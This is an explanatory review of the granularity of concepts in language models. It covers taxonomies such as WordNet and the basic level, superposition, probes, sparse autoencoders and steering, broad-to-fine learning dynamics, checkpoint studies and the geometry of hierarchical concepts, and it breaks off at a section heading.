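# How fine-grained or coarse the concepts learned by language models are

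## Concepts, levels of specificity and how a model's internals are read

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Interpretability research tries to work out what such a network represents internally and how it uses those representations. Much of this work looks for concepts, which are properties that many inputs can share, such as "bird" or "written in French". A concept's granularity is how narrow or broad it is, meaning how many different cases it covers. Whether a model has one concept of a programming error or several dozen matters to anyone who wants to detect errors from the model's internals or make the model produce fewer of them. This is hard to settle because every method for looking inside a model affects how fine-grained its concepts appear.

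The subject of the sentence "A robin landed on the fence" is a robin, and also a bird, an animal and an organism. All four descriptions are true, so they can be distinguished only by changing the sentence. If the robin is replaced with a wren, "robin" no longer applies but the other three do. If it is replaced with a beetle, only "animal" and "organism" apply, and if the sentence becomes "Ivy covered the fence," only "organism" does. A model that processes the original sentence might represent any one of these concepts, some of them, or all four.

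### Three meanings of granularity

The word covers at least three things in the literature, and results about one of them often pass for results about another.

The most familiar sense of granularity is a concept's level in an is-a hierarchy, where robin falls under bird, bird under animal, and animal under organism. Linguists call "bird" a hypernym of "robin" and "robin" a hyponym of "bird". Granularity in this sense is a property of the concepts themselves and doesn't depend on language models.

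Researchers also use the word for the number of units into which a tool divides a model's internal activity. Each unit has to cover more of that activity in a tool with 500 units than in one with 100,000. But adding units does not necessarily make the concepts narrower. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues compared small and large versions of one such tool in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They found that some of the additional units in the large version were finer versions of units in the small one, while others carried information that the small version had missed.

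A representation can also capture graded detail within a single category. People judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin is (psychologists call this typicality), and a representation that records only whether something is a bird loses that difference. A model could have a detailed internal ordering of birds, from robin to penguin, without having a separate concept for any species.

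### WordNet and the basic level

Researchers need a hierarchy independent of the model under study to judge whether one concept is broader than another. The usual choice is WordNet, a lexical database of English that George Miller's group at Princeton began in 1985. It groups near-synonyms into sets and links the sets according to how their meanings are related. It links nouns mainly by the "is-a" relation, and every chain of these links ends at a single root, "entity".

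WordNet measures distances between concepts unevenly. It takes seven steps to get from "dog" to "animal" (canine, carnivore, placental, mammal, vertebrate, chordate, animal) where everyday speech takes one, so a distance of two or three links means different things in different parts of WordNet. Its hierarchy also works better for conifers than for fear or happiness. And a noun can have more than one parent, so WordNet is a graph, not a tree. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) use WordNet to define is-a relations, with a chain from owl through bird and animal to organism. They needed a tree, so for each word they kept the parents that placed it deepest. They then removed words that were ambiguous within their candidate set or missing from the vocabulary of Gemma, an open model from Google, and linked the remaining words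 across the gaps. These steps are reasonable, but the resulting distances depend partly on the researchers' choices.

WordNet also treats every level as equal, but people don't. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* that one level in a hierarchy of concrete objects is privileged. They called it the basic level, the most inclusive level at which the members of a category still share many attributes. In their first experiment, 200 students listed the attributes of 90 objects from nine taxonomies, and the experimenters counted those given by at least six students. "Furniture" had three such attributes. "Table", "lamp" and "chair" averaged nine, and narrower kinds such as "kitchen chair" averaged only 10.3. Most of the added attributes come with the step from "furniture" to "chair", so "chair" is at the basic level.

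"Bird" unexpectedly showed the pattern of a basic category. The team had classed it as a broad category, with "sparrow", "eagle" and "cardinal" as the basic ones, but it already had 11 attributes, against an average of 14.7 for the three species. In a later experiment, students wrote names under pictures, and 1,595 of the 1,618 names were at the basic level. They wrote "chair" even in packets where "furniture" would have been enough to tell the picture from the rest.

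The basic level depends on the person and the domain. In *Object Categories and Expertise*, Tanaka and Taylor (1991) showed pictures to 12 bird experts and 12 dog experts, all with at least ten years' experience. The bird experts named birds at the level of "robin" on 74% of trials. The dog experts named dogs by breed on 40%, and Tanaka and Taylor suggest that quick identification is less central to dog expertise. Outside their own field, both groups mostly said "bird" or "dog". A language model learns from text by birdwatchers and by everyone else, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to have one preferred level.

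### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own vector of numbers (Shu, Wu and colleagues, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025), called its activation. In the smaller Gemma model that Nava and Wyart used, this vector has 2,048 entries. Single entries and neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for concepts in combinations of entries.

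The working assumption behind most such searches is the linear representation hypothesis, by which a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as a sum:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here f(x) is the model's representation of the input x, each a is a fixed direction, and each z measures how strongly the corresponding property is present. Researchers call these properties the model's features. Almost all the z's are zero for any given input. In this picture, the activation for "robin" in the fence sentence might be the sum of a bird direction, a robin direction, one for being the subject of a verb, and dozens of others.

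Papers differ in how much they take the linear representation hypothesis to claim. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) says that a vector represents an attribute if adding it to the model's representation makes that attribute more probable in the output. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that activations are sums of feature directions from the further claim that a linear readout can recover each feature from the sum. The first can hold without the second. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. Some concepts do not fit a single direction. Leask and colleagues cite work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle in the representations of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

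There is also a problem of room. A space with 2,048 dimensions has only 2,048 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model that kept robins, wrens, base64 strings and Wimbledon finals apart would soon run out. The proposed answer is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in very small networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) restates their set-up in two lines:

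x = W f

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

The network compresses a list f of M features into a vector x with N entries, where N is smaller than M, and is trained to rebuild the list from x. When many features are active at the same time, no solution rebuilds the list well. When features are rarely active, training finds directions that are nearly perpendicular, with some overlap. For instance, five features can share a plane by pointing at the corners of a regular pentagon. Each active feature then adds about 31% of its strength (the cosine of 72 degrees) to the values computed for its neighbours. A negative bias b, together with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes this interference as long as few features are active at once.

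Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what generalises from this to real networks. If something similar does happen in them, a model is unlikely to have to choose between levels of specificity for lack of capacity. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that the number of features that fit can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if every feature has to be linearly readable. A model would have room for separate directions for organism, animal, bird and robin. The proof doesn't show that models use this room, and features are hard to count. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), whether a layer is found to hold more features than dimensions depends on which features one tests for, how much error one tolerates and what kind of decoder one allows.

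### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A linear probe is a linear classifier applied to activations. To build one for "bird", a researcher collects sentences, labels each as being about a bird or not, records the activations x at some layer, and fits a weight vector w and a constant c so that w·x + c is positive for the bird sentences and negative for the rest. If the probe also works on new sentences, a linear function of that layer's activations can recover the distinction, but this does not show that later layers use it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, lists linear probes for geographical position, dates and whether a statement is true.

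A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, works without labels. It is a small separate network that rebuilds activations out of a few active units drawn from a large set. Its units are called latents. In the notation of Leask and colleagues, slightly shortened:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation x by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies a function σ, often ReLU, that leaves most entries of f at zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction in activation space, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by the latent's value. Training minimizes a loss that combines the squared error of the reconstruction with S(f), a penalty on active latents that in the simplest version is the sum of their values. Reducing one tends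 to increase the other, and the constant λ sets their relative weight. Some designs add a further term, for example to activate latents that would otherwise stay at zero on every input.

These equations don't specify what a latent means. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to find out, which is to gather the texts on which the latent is active and have a language model propose a common label. The breadth of that label is also a guess, because twenty passages about songbirds fit both "birds" and "songbirds". Checking whether the latent is also active on text about other birds, such as penguins, would help distinguish the two.

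Two numbers describe an SAE for most purposes: dictionary size and L0. Dictionary size, or width, is the number of latents, which the person training the SAE sets in advance. Leask and colleagues used sizes from 768 to 98,304 on a single layer of the smallest GPT-2, and Peng and colleagues used sizes from 512 to 131,072. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. A larger λ lowers it, and some designs fix the number of active latents directly. Both numbers affect granularity. A wide dictionary has more latents available for narrow cases. A low L0 favors latents that each capture a lot of information on their own. The penalty does not depend on taxonomy, so one latent that covers everything about robins can incur a smaller penalty than separate latents for organism, animal, bird and robin firing together.

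In steering, a researcher intervenes on a model as it runs, either by adding a vector to its activations or by changing a latent's value and feeding the altered reconstruction back in, and then observes what the model writes. Hussein and colleagues demonstrate it by turning up a "cats" latent. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) points out that steering, like probing, rests on the linear representation hypothesis. Steering between concepts in a hierarchy has a natural standard of precision, which Nava and Wyart attribute to earlier work by Park and colleagues. Pushing the model from "bird" towards "fish" should change which animal it represents without changing the probability that what it represents is an animal.

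### The level of the instrument and the level of the model

A probe finds concepts at the level of specificity set by its labels, and a dictionary finds them at a level that depends on its size, so neither method alone shows which level the model itself uses.

A probe's success at detecting birds does not show whether the model has a single direction for "bird". Suppose a model had nearly perpendicular directions for robin, wren, penguin and every other species, but none for "bird". A probe trained on bird labels would still succeed, because the sum of the species directions gives a high reading for any bird and a low one for anything else. A steering vector built from the same labels is ambiguous in the same way, since adding that sum would presumably also make the model write about birds. A probe's failure is somewhat more informative. If no probe can tell robins from wrens at a given layer,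 the model probably does not separate them there, at least not linearly.

A dictionary is learned without labels, but its settings still affect how specific its units are. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports an example from Pythia-160M, a small research model. With the paper's own sparse coding method, one unit associated with plants in a smaller dictionary corresponded to several units for plant species, cultivation and flowers in a dictionary four times the size. This kind of change is usually called feature splitting. A standard SAE on the same model kept almost the same plant unit at both sizes. The model was the same in all these comparisons, so the difference between "plants" and "plant species, cultivation, flowers" came from the method and the dictionary size.

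Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective, and advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task. Peng and colleagues are more hopeful that the level of detail is a property of the model. They prove that if a model's representations are exactly sparse sums of features, and the features occur in rich enough combinations, then only one efficient dictionary describes them. Any smaller dictionary that is still exact must use at least twice as many features on some input.

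The condition of rich combinations fails for is-a hierarchies, however, since there are no robins that are not birds. Peng and colleagues therefore give a separate theorem for nested features. It predicts that a large enough dictionary, with sparsity set appropriately, will recover both the broad concept and the narrow one. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with three hierarchies: word prefixes, places and species. At every level of all three, recovery was best at one of the two largest sizes, about 65,000 and 131,000 latents. This is decent evidence that a wider dictionary can gain narrow concepts without losing broad ones. However, it comes from embedding models, and the experimenters had to supply the hierarchies they scored the latents against.

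## Whether broad distinctions are learned before fine ones: theory and training checkpoints

The evidence so far comes from finished models. A model may also learn "animal" and "bird" at different times during training, which gives researchers another way to separate the two concepts. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and researchers can apply the same measurement to each one. Because the measurement stays the same, a change in the measured level of detail reflects a change in the model.

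Research in psychology suggests that broad distinctions are learned before fine ones. Children generally learn to tell animals from plants before they learn to tell birds from fish, and small neural networks trained on facts about living things learned these distinctions in the same order. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains this order using a network simple enough to solve exactly.

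### How a deep linear network learns a hierarchy

The network receives an item, say a canary, and predicts its properties, such as being able to fly. It has two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

Here x identifies the item, ŷ is the list of predicted properties, and W₁ and W₂ are the matrices that training adjusts. A single matrix could compute the same function, since the product of two matrices is itself a matrix, but the second layer changes the order in which the network learns.

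What the network has to learn is the matrix of correlations between items and properties. Saxe and colleagues take this matrix apart by singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple patterns, or modes:

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v gives every item a position along a dimension, each u gives the properties that go with that dimension, and the singular value s measures how much of the data the mode accounts for. In their example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one mode puts the animals on one side and the plants on the other, and associates the ability to move with the animals. Weaker modes separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

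Suppose that training starts from very small random weights and takes small steps, and that the inputs for different items are uncorrelated and equally frequent. Then each mode develops independently of the others. The strength a with which the network has learned a mode follows an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

It starts at a small value a₀ and levels off at s. The constant τ depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. If the starting value is ε, the time that a needs to come within ε of s is approximately

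t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

The logarithm changes slowly, so a mode with twice the singular value takes roughly half as long to learn. This happens because the updates to each matrix are multiplied by the other matrix. Both matrices start close to zero, so a mode hardly grows at first. Its updates get larger as it grows, and a strong mode gets through this slow phase sooner. A network with a single layer of weights lacks this feedback, so its learning time is τ ln(s/ε), which is nearly the same for every mode.

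These equations do not include a hierarchy, so Saxe and colleagues generated hierarchical data from a simple model of evolution. In the model, properties pass down a branching tree and have a small chance of changing along each branch, so items with a recent common ancestor end up similar. They showed that the modes of such data follow the branches of the tree, and that broader splits have larger singular values. A deep linear network that starts from small weights therefore learns this kind of data from broad to fine, while a shallow one learns every level at about the same time.

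### A tree with four leaves

A small example with two birds (a robin and a wren) and two trees (an oak and a pine) shows how large the effect is. Each item has similarity 1 with itself, 0.6 with the other member of its group and 0.2 with each member of the other group. The eigenvectors of this four-by-four matrix are the splits of the hierarchy. The eigenvalue for the split between birds and trees, calculated from the robin's row, is 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.2.

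If each entry of the matrix is the inner product of two items' property lists (a Gram matrix), the singular values in the learning equations are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues. The last column below gives the time at which a reaches half of s, using the square roots as the singular values and a starting value of 0.001 for every mode.

| Pattern over robin, wren, oak, pine | Eigenvalue | Singular value | Half learned at |
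| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| + + + + (what all four share) | 2.0 | 1.41 | 2.6τ |
| + + − − (birds against trees) | 1.2 | 1.10 | 3.2τ |
| + − 0 0 (robin against wren) | 0.4 | 0.63 | 5.1τ |
| 0 0 + − (oak against pine) | 0.4 | 0.63 | 5.1τ |

To leading order, the two fine splits take about 1.7 times as long to learn as the broad one, a ratio of √(1.2/0.4). The logarithm reduces this ratio to 1.6 for the starting value used here. The stages are still fairly distinct because the curves are steep. When the network has half learned the difference between birds and trees, it has learned about 8% of the difference between a robin and a wren. When it has half learned the difference between a robin and a wren, it has learned 98% of the broad split. With a single layer of weights, all four patterns would be half learned at 0.69τ.

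The delay depends on how alike the siblings are. Raising the sibling similarity from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the leading-order ratio from 1.7 to 3.9. The delay also depends on what the network predicts. If the target were the similarity matrix itself, the singular values would equal the eigenvalues, and the ratio at a similarity of 0.6 would be 3. So for data of this kind, the theory determines the order in which distinctions are learned, but the delay could be anything from barely measurable to large.

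The theory also predicts that the network will temporarily overgeneralize. After it has separated animals from plants, but before it has separated birds from fish, it treats a salmon partly as a generic animal, so its prediction that a salmon can fly rises for a while and then falls. Saxe and colleagues connect this with children who are sure that worms have bones, a false belief that no experience with worms could have taught them. They also prove that shallow networks never make such errors. This would allow a test on language models that needs neither probes nor dictionaries. An early checkpoint should give too much probability to statements that give fish the traits of birds, and a later one should give less.

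### How small a category can be, and how typical its members are

The same analysis sets a limit on how narrow a learnable category can be. Saxe and colleagues consider a category hidden in noise. It has K_o members out of N_o items, and its members tend to share K_f of the N_f properties. A shared property occurs in a member with probability p, and everywhere else properties occur with the lower probability q. Whether the network finds the category depends on a single number, which they call its coherence:

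C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

The network learns a category only if C is above 1, and learns it better the higher C is. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a signal-to-noise ratio (the bracketed term) of 1, K_o K_f has to exceed about 1,265. A category of 40 items with 40 shared properties meets this threshold, but a category of ten items would need at least 127 shared properties. Narrow concepts are therefore learnable, but their members must share more properties than those of broad concepts. Wrens might share enough, though an arbitrary set such as red things that cannot swim probably would not.

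The same modes also account for typicality. An item's position on the bird-fish dimension is a weighted sum of its properties, with weights set by correlations across the whole data set. A sparrow shares more properties with other birds than a penguin does, so it sits further out on the bird side, and that dimension contributes more strongly to the network's predictions about it. All positions on a dimension grow in proportion during training, so the ordering from sparrow to penguin is present as soon as the bird-fish dimension is. In this model, then, graded detail within a category (the third sense of granularity above) does not need a later stage of learning.

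### When a middle level comes first

Whether broad distinctions are learned before fine ones depends on the data as much as on the network, and for some hierarchies the order is different. In the four-leaf tree, the broad split is stronger whenever siblings are more similar to each other than to items across the root, but with one more level this condition is no longer enough. Suppose there are eight species, two each of birds, fish, trees and flowers, and the two species in each group have a similarity of 0.6. The similarity is −0.2 between birds and fish and between trees and flowers, and 0 between every animal and every plant. The split between animals and plants then has an eigenvalue of 1.2, the splits of birds from fish and of trees from flowers have 2.0, and the splits between species within a group have 0.4. The network would learn to tell birds from fish first, animals from plants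 second and species last.

Saxe and colleagues suggest that negative similarity of this kind may produce the basic-level advantage, the preference for "chair" over "furniture" and "kitchen chair" that Rosch and colleagues measured. They also note that the naming studies behind that advantage mostly involve older children and adults, while the broad-to-fine order appears before children can speak, so the two findings need not conflict. Because of the reversal, however, researchers must measure the similarities in a language model's training data before they can use the theory to predict the order in which the model learns distinctions.

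### From lists of properties to ordinary text

A language model doesn't receive a table of items and properties. It receives text, in which "robin" occurs near "nest" and "bird" and only rarely near "organism". Nava and Wyart note that the earlier theory assumes a supervised task and so does not cover models that learn from raw text. They start from word co-occurrence instead, and work with word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector. For two words i and j they define

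M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j)

where P_ij is the probability that the two words occur near each other and P_iP_j is what that probability would be if they were independent. M is positive for words that occur together more often than chance, and always lies between −2 and 2. Word2vec's vectors approximately consist of the leading eigenvectors of this matrix, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. The number of dimensions sets how many eigenvectors the vectors include, so a wider embedding adds finer patterns to the ones already there.

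The theorem assumes that M_ij depends only on the number of steps between the two words in the WordNet tree, that it is positive and falls with every additional step, and that the tree is regular, meaning that all nodes at a given depth have the same number of branches (the main proof uses two everywhere). Nava and Wyart checked the first two assumptions on English Wikipedia and found that average co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with distance, along the curve f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235d). It also falls with distance among pairs whose lowest common ancestor lies at the same depth, so the decline isn't just an effect of how specific that ancestor is. However, the theorem doesn't account for how individual word pairs vary around these averages, and its third assumption doesn't hold for WordNet, which is far from regular.

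Under these assumptions, swapping the two branches below any node leaves all distances in the tree unchanged. The proof uses this symmetry to show that the eigenvectors fall into two families. Eigenvectors in the first family have the same value for all words at a given depth, so they do not distinguish between branches. Each eigenvector in the second family belongs to one node. It is zero for every word that is not below that node, and words at the same depth on opposite sides of the node have values of equal size and opposite sign. In each node's leading eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue, the values are positive for all words in one branch and negative for all words in the other.

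The order comes from comparing the nodes. Each node has its own small matrix, or block, with one row for every level below it, and the largest eigenvalue of the block gives the strength of the split at that node. In the organism tree that Nava and Wyart use as an illustration, "organism" branches into "animal" and "plant", "animal" into "bird" and "fish", and "plant" into "tree" and "flower". The block for "animal" has a single entry, f(0) − f(2), which is 1.80 on the fitted curve. The block for "organism" has two rows:

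1.80  0.74

0.74  2.11

Its upper-left entry describes the contrast between "animal" and "plant", which are siblings like "bird" and "fish", so the entry is again 1.80. The block for the lower node is therefore a corner of the block for the higher one, and this nesting holds at every depth. By Cauchy's interlacing theorem, adding a row and a column to a symmetric matrix cannot reduce its largest eigenvalue. Here the eigenvalue increases from 1.80 to 2.71 because the higher split involves more words, with "bird" and "fish" aligning with "animal" and "tree" and "flower" aligning with "plant".

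The pattern common to all seven words has an eigenvalue of 3.47, so it comes first, followed by animals against plants, and then the two lower splits together. This is the same order as in the four-leaf tree, although this tree also contains words for the categories themselves. The order holds only for the leading eigenvector of each node. The second eigenvalue of the "organism" block is 1.20, so the corresponding pattern comes after both of the finer splits.

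### The test on word2vec and Gemma 2B

To see whether real vectors behave this way, Nava and Wyart drew regular trees of 15 words out of WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 root words. For each tree they computed two matrices of inner products between the words, one from the fitted curve and one from the actual vectors. They then took the top k eigenvectors of each and measured how far the two sets span the same space:

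g(k) = (1/k) ‖U_kᵀV_k‖²

The columns of U_k and V_k are the two sets of eigenvectors, and the norm is the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if the spaces coincide and averages k/15 for a random space. It compares whole spaces because splits at the same level have equal eigenvalues. Any mixture of those splits is an equally good eigenvector, so comparing eigenvectors one at a time would produce false mismatches.

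The first of two controls assigned vectors to the wrong words across the entire vocabulary. The second, stricter control kept the 15 vectors of a tree and shuffled only their positions within it. Word2vec scored well above both, as did the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, which the model compares with its final activation to calculate how likely each token is to come next. WordNet has 144 suitable roots for smaller trees of seven words, and the trees from most of these roots still scored above the stricter control.

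Nava and Wyart also tested activations inside the network by feeding single words such as "Cat" to Gemma and to a small Llama model from Meta and reading the middle layer. Alignment with the theory was higher than for the shuffles but far lower than for the unembeddings. They did not search for a better layer or prompt, so the set-up may partly explain the weak signal. The clearest evidence for the coarse-to-fine pattern therefore comes from a fixed table of vectors, one per token, whereas most of the probing and dictionary studies discussed in this report examine activations in context.

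The theorem describes the sizes of eigenvalues in a finished embedding, not when the corresponding patterns are learned. Inferring order from size requires something like the dynamics of Saxe and colleagues, in which stronger patterns emerge earlier. This inference is plausible for word2vec, which is close to a linear factorisation of M. For transformers, the type of network behind current language models, it is a guess, and Nava and Wyart list training dynamics as an open problem. Their result still gives a reason to expect broad distinctions to be strong in language models. If word statistics already put animals and plants far apart, a model needs no special mechanism for taxonomies.

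### OLMo-7B and 34 human categories

Training checkpoints let researchers observe the order of learning more directly. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) followed OLMo-7B, an open language model, through 57 checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 557,000. They used 1,049 items that psychologists in the 1970s had sorted into 34 categories, such as furniture, fruit and birds. They grouped the model's activations for these items with a standard clustering algorithm set to produce 34 clusters. They measured how well the clusters matched the human categories using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings.

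AMI rose from near zero at step 1,000 to about 0.45 at step 100,000, and only slowly after that. Shani and colleagues describe this as 80% of the final agreement within 10% of training, but step 100,000 is 18% of the way to step 557,000, in both steps and tokens. The 80% probably does refer to step 100,000, since 0.45 is roughly 80% of 0.55, the peak score they give for finished models, so the 10% looks like a slip. Even with the corrected figure of 18%, most of the agreement appears early in training.

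From step 100,000 to about step 500,000, the layer with the best agreement moved from 29 to 23. Shani and colleagues interpret this as a shift to a more efficient encoding, and report that other measures, such as the network's sparsity and effective dimensionality, also changed quickly at first and slowly afterwards. A researcher who examined only layer 29 throughout training could mistake the move for a change in the concepts themselves.

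Early category formation is compatible with the theory, but the data provide little evidence about whether broad categories form before fine ones. None of the 34 categories contains another in the way that "furniture" contains "chair". The categories do differ in breadth, since by the attribute counts of Rosch and colleagues, "bird" behaves like a basic category and "furniture" like a broad one. One could compare when these two form, but a single pair would be weak evidence.

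The timing of the rise is also known only roughly. Individual checkpoints fluctuate, and the smooth curve in the paper comes from six of them. Nearly all of the rise falls between the first two, at steps 1,000 and 101,000, and the full series has about ten checkpoints in that interval. A useful extension would be to cluster the same items into two or three groups and into a hundred, and compare each grouping with human categories at the matching level. Shani and colleagues already varied the number of clusters for finished models, so doing the same for checkpoints would take little extra work.

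### Tokens before concepts

In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) report what looks like the opposite order. They studied six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained mainly on English and Japanese, at steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240. For each checkpoint, they trained a new sparse autoencoder on the output of layer 12, the middle of the network. Each autoencoder had 32,768 latents, of which exactly 32 were active on any token. They then collected up to 50 texts for each latent and sorted the first 100 latents by hand.

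A latent counted as token-level if it was active on only one token, such as "cat", and as concept-level if it was active on expressions with the same meaning, such as "cat" and its Japanese equivalent, or with related meanings, such as "cat" and "dog". At step 100, most latents had no pattern a reader could name. Token-level latents became more common up to the middle of training, and concept-level latents increased after that. At step 10,000, for instance, one latent was active on the word "known" and another on the Japanese word for equipment. In the finished model, one was active where a text defines a term and another where it describes the smell, colour or state of a substance, in either English or Japanese.

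Inaba and colleagues summarise this as fine-grained knowledge first and abstract knowledge later. They use "fine-grained" to describe how many different word forms a latent covers, which has little to do with taxonomic level. A latent active only on the token "animal" is as fine-grained in this sense as one active only on "robin". A latent for cats and dogs and a latent for all living things would both count as concept-level. So their categories cannot show whether the model separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish.

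Both results could be true of the same model. It would first learn to distinguish individual words, then learn which words belong together, starting with broad groups and moving to narrower ones. Saxe and colleagues' network skips the first stage because its input already identifies the item. The results would conflict if a language model grouped songbirds together well before it grouped animals together.

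The results may also depend on the dictionary's settings. Inaba and colleagues used the same dictionary size and number of active latents at every checkpoint, and tested these settings on the finished model. As they acknowledge, a dictionary can split or merge concepts depending on its size. A size that suits the last checkpoint may be too large or too small for an earlier one, where the activations carry different information. Some of the shift from tokens to concepts might therefore reflect how well the dictionary fits each checkpoint. Latents tied to one language also became more common up to mid-training, and later more latents responded to both languages. This shift is harder to attribute to the dictionary's fit, since it rests on an automatic count over all 32,768 latents.

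The wide spacing of the checkpoints also makes it hard to tell in what order the distinctions within a taxonomy are learned. Among the first five, each comes at ten times the training step of the one before. If fine splits take 1.7 times as long to learn as broad ones, as in the four-leaf example, both will usually appear between the same two checkpoints. Each dictionary was also trained from scratch, so latent 4 at one checkpoint doesn't correspond to latent 4 at the next, and researchers can't track whether a "bird" latent divides into species. A crosscoder, a dictionary whose latents are shared across several sets of activations, could in principle follow one latent through all the checkpoints. Inaba and colleagues say that concurrent work by Xu and colleagues tracks how features form during training but lacks a quantitative evaluation.

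### Measuring the order within one taxonomy

*Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a taxonomy, because it takes WordNet's is-a links as the structure of word meaning and looks for that structure in activations over the course of training. In both speech and text models, the geometry of the activations came to represent the structure of sounds, then of words, then of syntax. This is an order among kinds of linguistic structure, so it does not directly show whether models learn "animal" before "bird".

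According to Nava and Wyart, the work shows that a linear transformation of a model's activations can recover distances in the WordNet graph. This method could also test whether models learn broad distinctions first. If they do, the recovered distance between a robin and an oak should approach its final value at an earlier checkpoint than the distance between a robin and a wren. Scoring near and far pairs separately would show this if the checkpoints were close enough together to detect a delay of less than a factor of two.

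An experiment would need to control for word frequency, because "bird" is much more common than "wren" and a model could learn common words first regardless of their place in the hierarchy. Saxe and colleagues' calculation avoids this problem by assuming that all items are equally frequent, and the matrix M avoids it by dividing out frequency, but neither approach applies to a model trained on ordinary text. An experiment would remove most of the problem if it compared species names of similar frequency and measured only when the model separates them into kingdoms and when it separates them into families.

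## Broad and narrow categories in the geometry of activations

Training checkpoints can show when a model learns "animal" and "bird", but not how the finished model stores one in relation to the other. The model could give the two concepts unrelated directions, or it could build "bird" out of "animal" plus whatever sets birds apart from other animals. These arrangements would produce different angles between the vectors for the two concepts, which researchers can measure.

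### How a concept gets a vector

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, define a concept's vector by its effect on the model's output. They work at the last step of the computation, where the model compares its final activation ℓ with the unembedding vector g(y) of each token y. The probability of y is proportional to e raised to the power ℓ · g(y), so adding a vector v to ℓ changes the log-odds of a token y₁ over a token y₀ by

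v · (g(y₁) − g(y₀))

The preceding text doesn't appear in this expression, so v has the same effect on these odds whatever the model has just read.

An animal vector should make animal words more likely. Park and colleagues also require that it not change the odds between narrower categories, such as birds and fish, or the odds on independent matters, such as whether the next word is English or French. If the vector had a larger inner product with "cat" than with "dog", adding it would also make "cat" more likely relative to "dog". The inner product must therefore be the same for all animal words. All other words must share another value, which a suitable choice of origin makes zero.

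These conditions fix a direction but not a length. Park and colleagues choose the length at which the vector's inner product with each word in the category equals its squared length. For the animal category, dividing the inner product by the squared length then gives 1 for every animal word and 0 for every other word. They first subtract the average unembedding vector from each unembedding vector and rescale the results so that they vary equally in all directions. They use this transformation to make independent concepts perpendicular.

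### Why the difference between child and parent is perpendicular to the parent

In a two-dimensional example, let the animal vector be (2, 0) and the bird vector (2, 1), and suppose that birds and fish are the only animals. The inner product of every animal word with the animal vector must equal that vector's squared length, 4, so every animal word has a first coordinate of 2. Bird words are at (2, 1), where their inner product with the bird vector is 5, its squared length. Fish words must have an inner product of zero with the bird vector, so they are at (2, −4). "Oak" is at the origin. The table shows how much two steering vectors change the log-odds of each word over "oak".

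| Vector added | robin (2, 1) | salmon (2, −4) | oak (0, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| animal = (2, 0) | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| bird − animal = (0, 1) | +1 | −4 | 0 |

Adding the animal vector raises "robin" and "salmon" equally, so the odds between them don't change. Subtracting the animal vector from the bird vector leaves (0, 1), which is perpendicular to (2, 0). In outline, the general argument is that the bird vector behaves like an ideal bird word. Its inner product with the animal vector is therefore the same as for any animal word, and

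animal · (bird − animal) = ‖animal‖² − ‖animal‖² = 0

In this geometry, a narrow concept's vector is its parent's vector plus a perpendicular refinement. The difference between two concepts with the same parent is also perpendicular to the parent. For example, bird minus fish is (0, 5), so steering from fish to bird changes the kind of animal without changing the activation's animal component.

The steering vector (0, 1) can slightly change the probability of an animal word. If "robin", "salmon" and "oak" start out equally likely, adding the vector raises the combined probability of the two animals from 67% to 73%, because "robin" gains more than "salmon" loses. The formal definition allows this because it requires steering to leave narrower and independent concepts unchanged, but not broader ones.

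### Tests on Gemma and LLaMA

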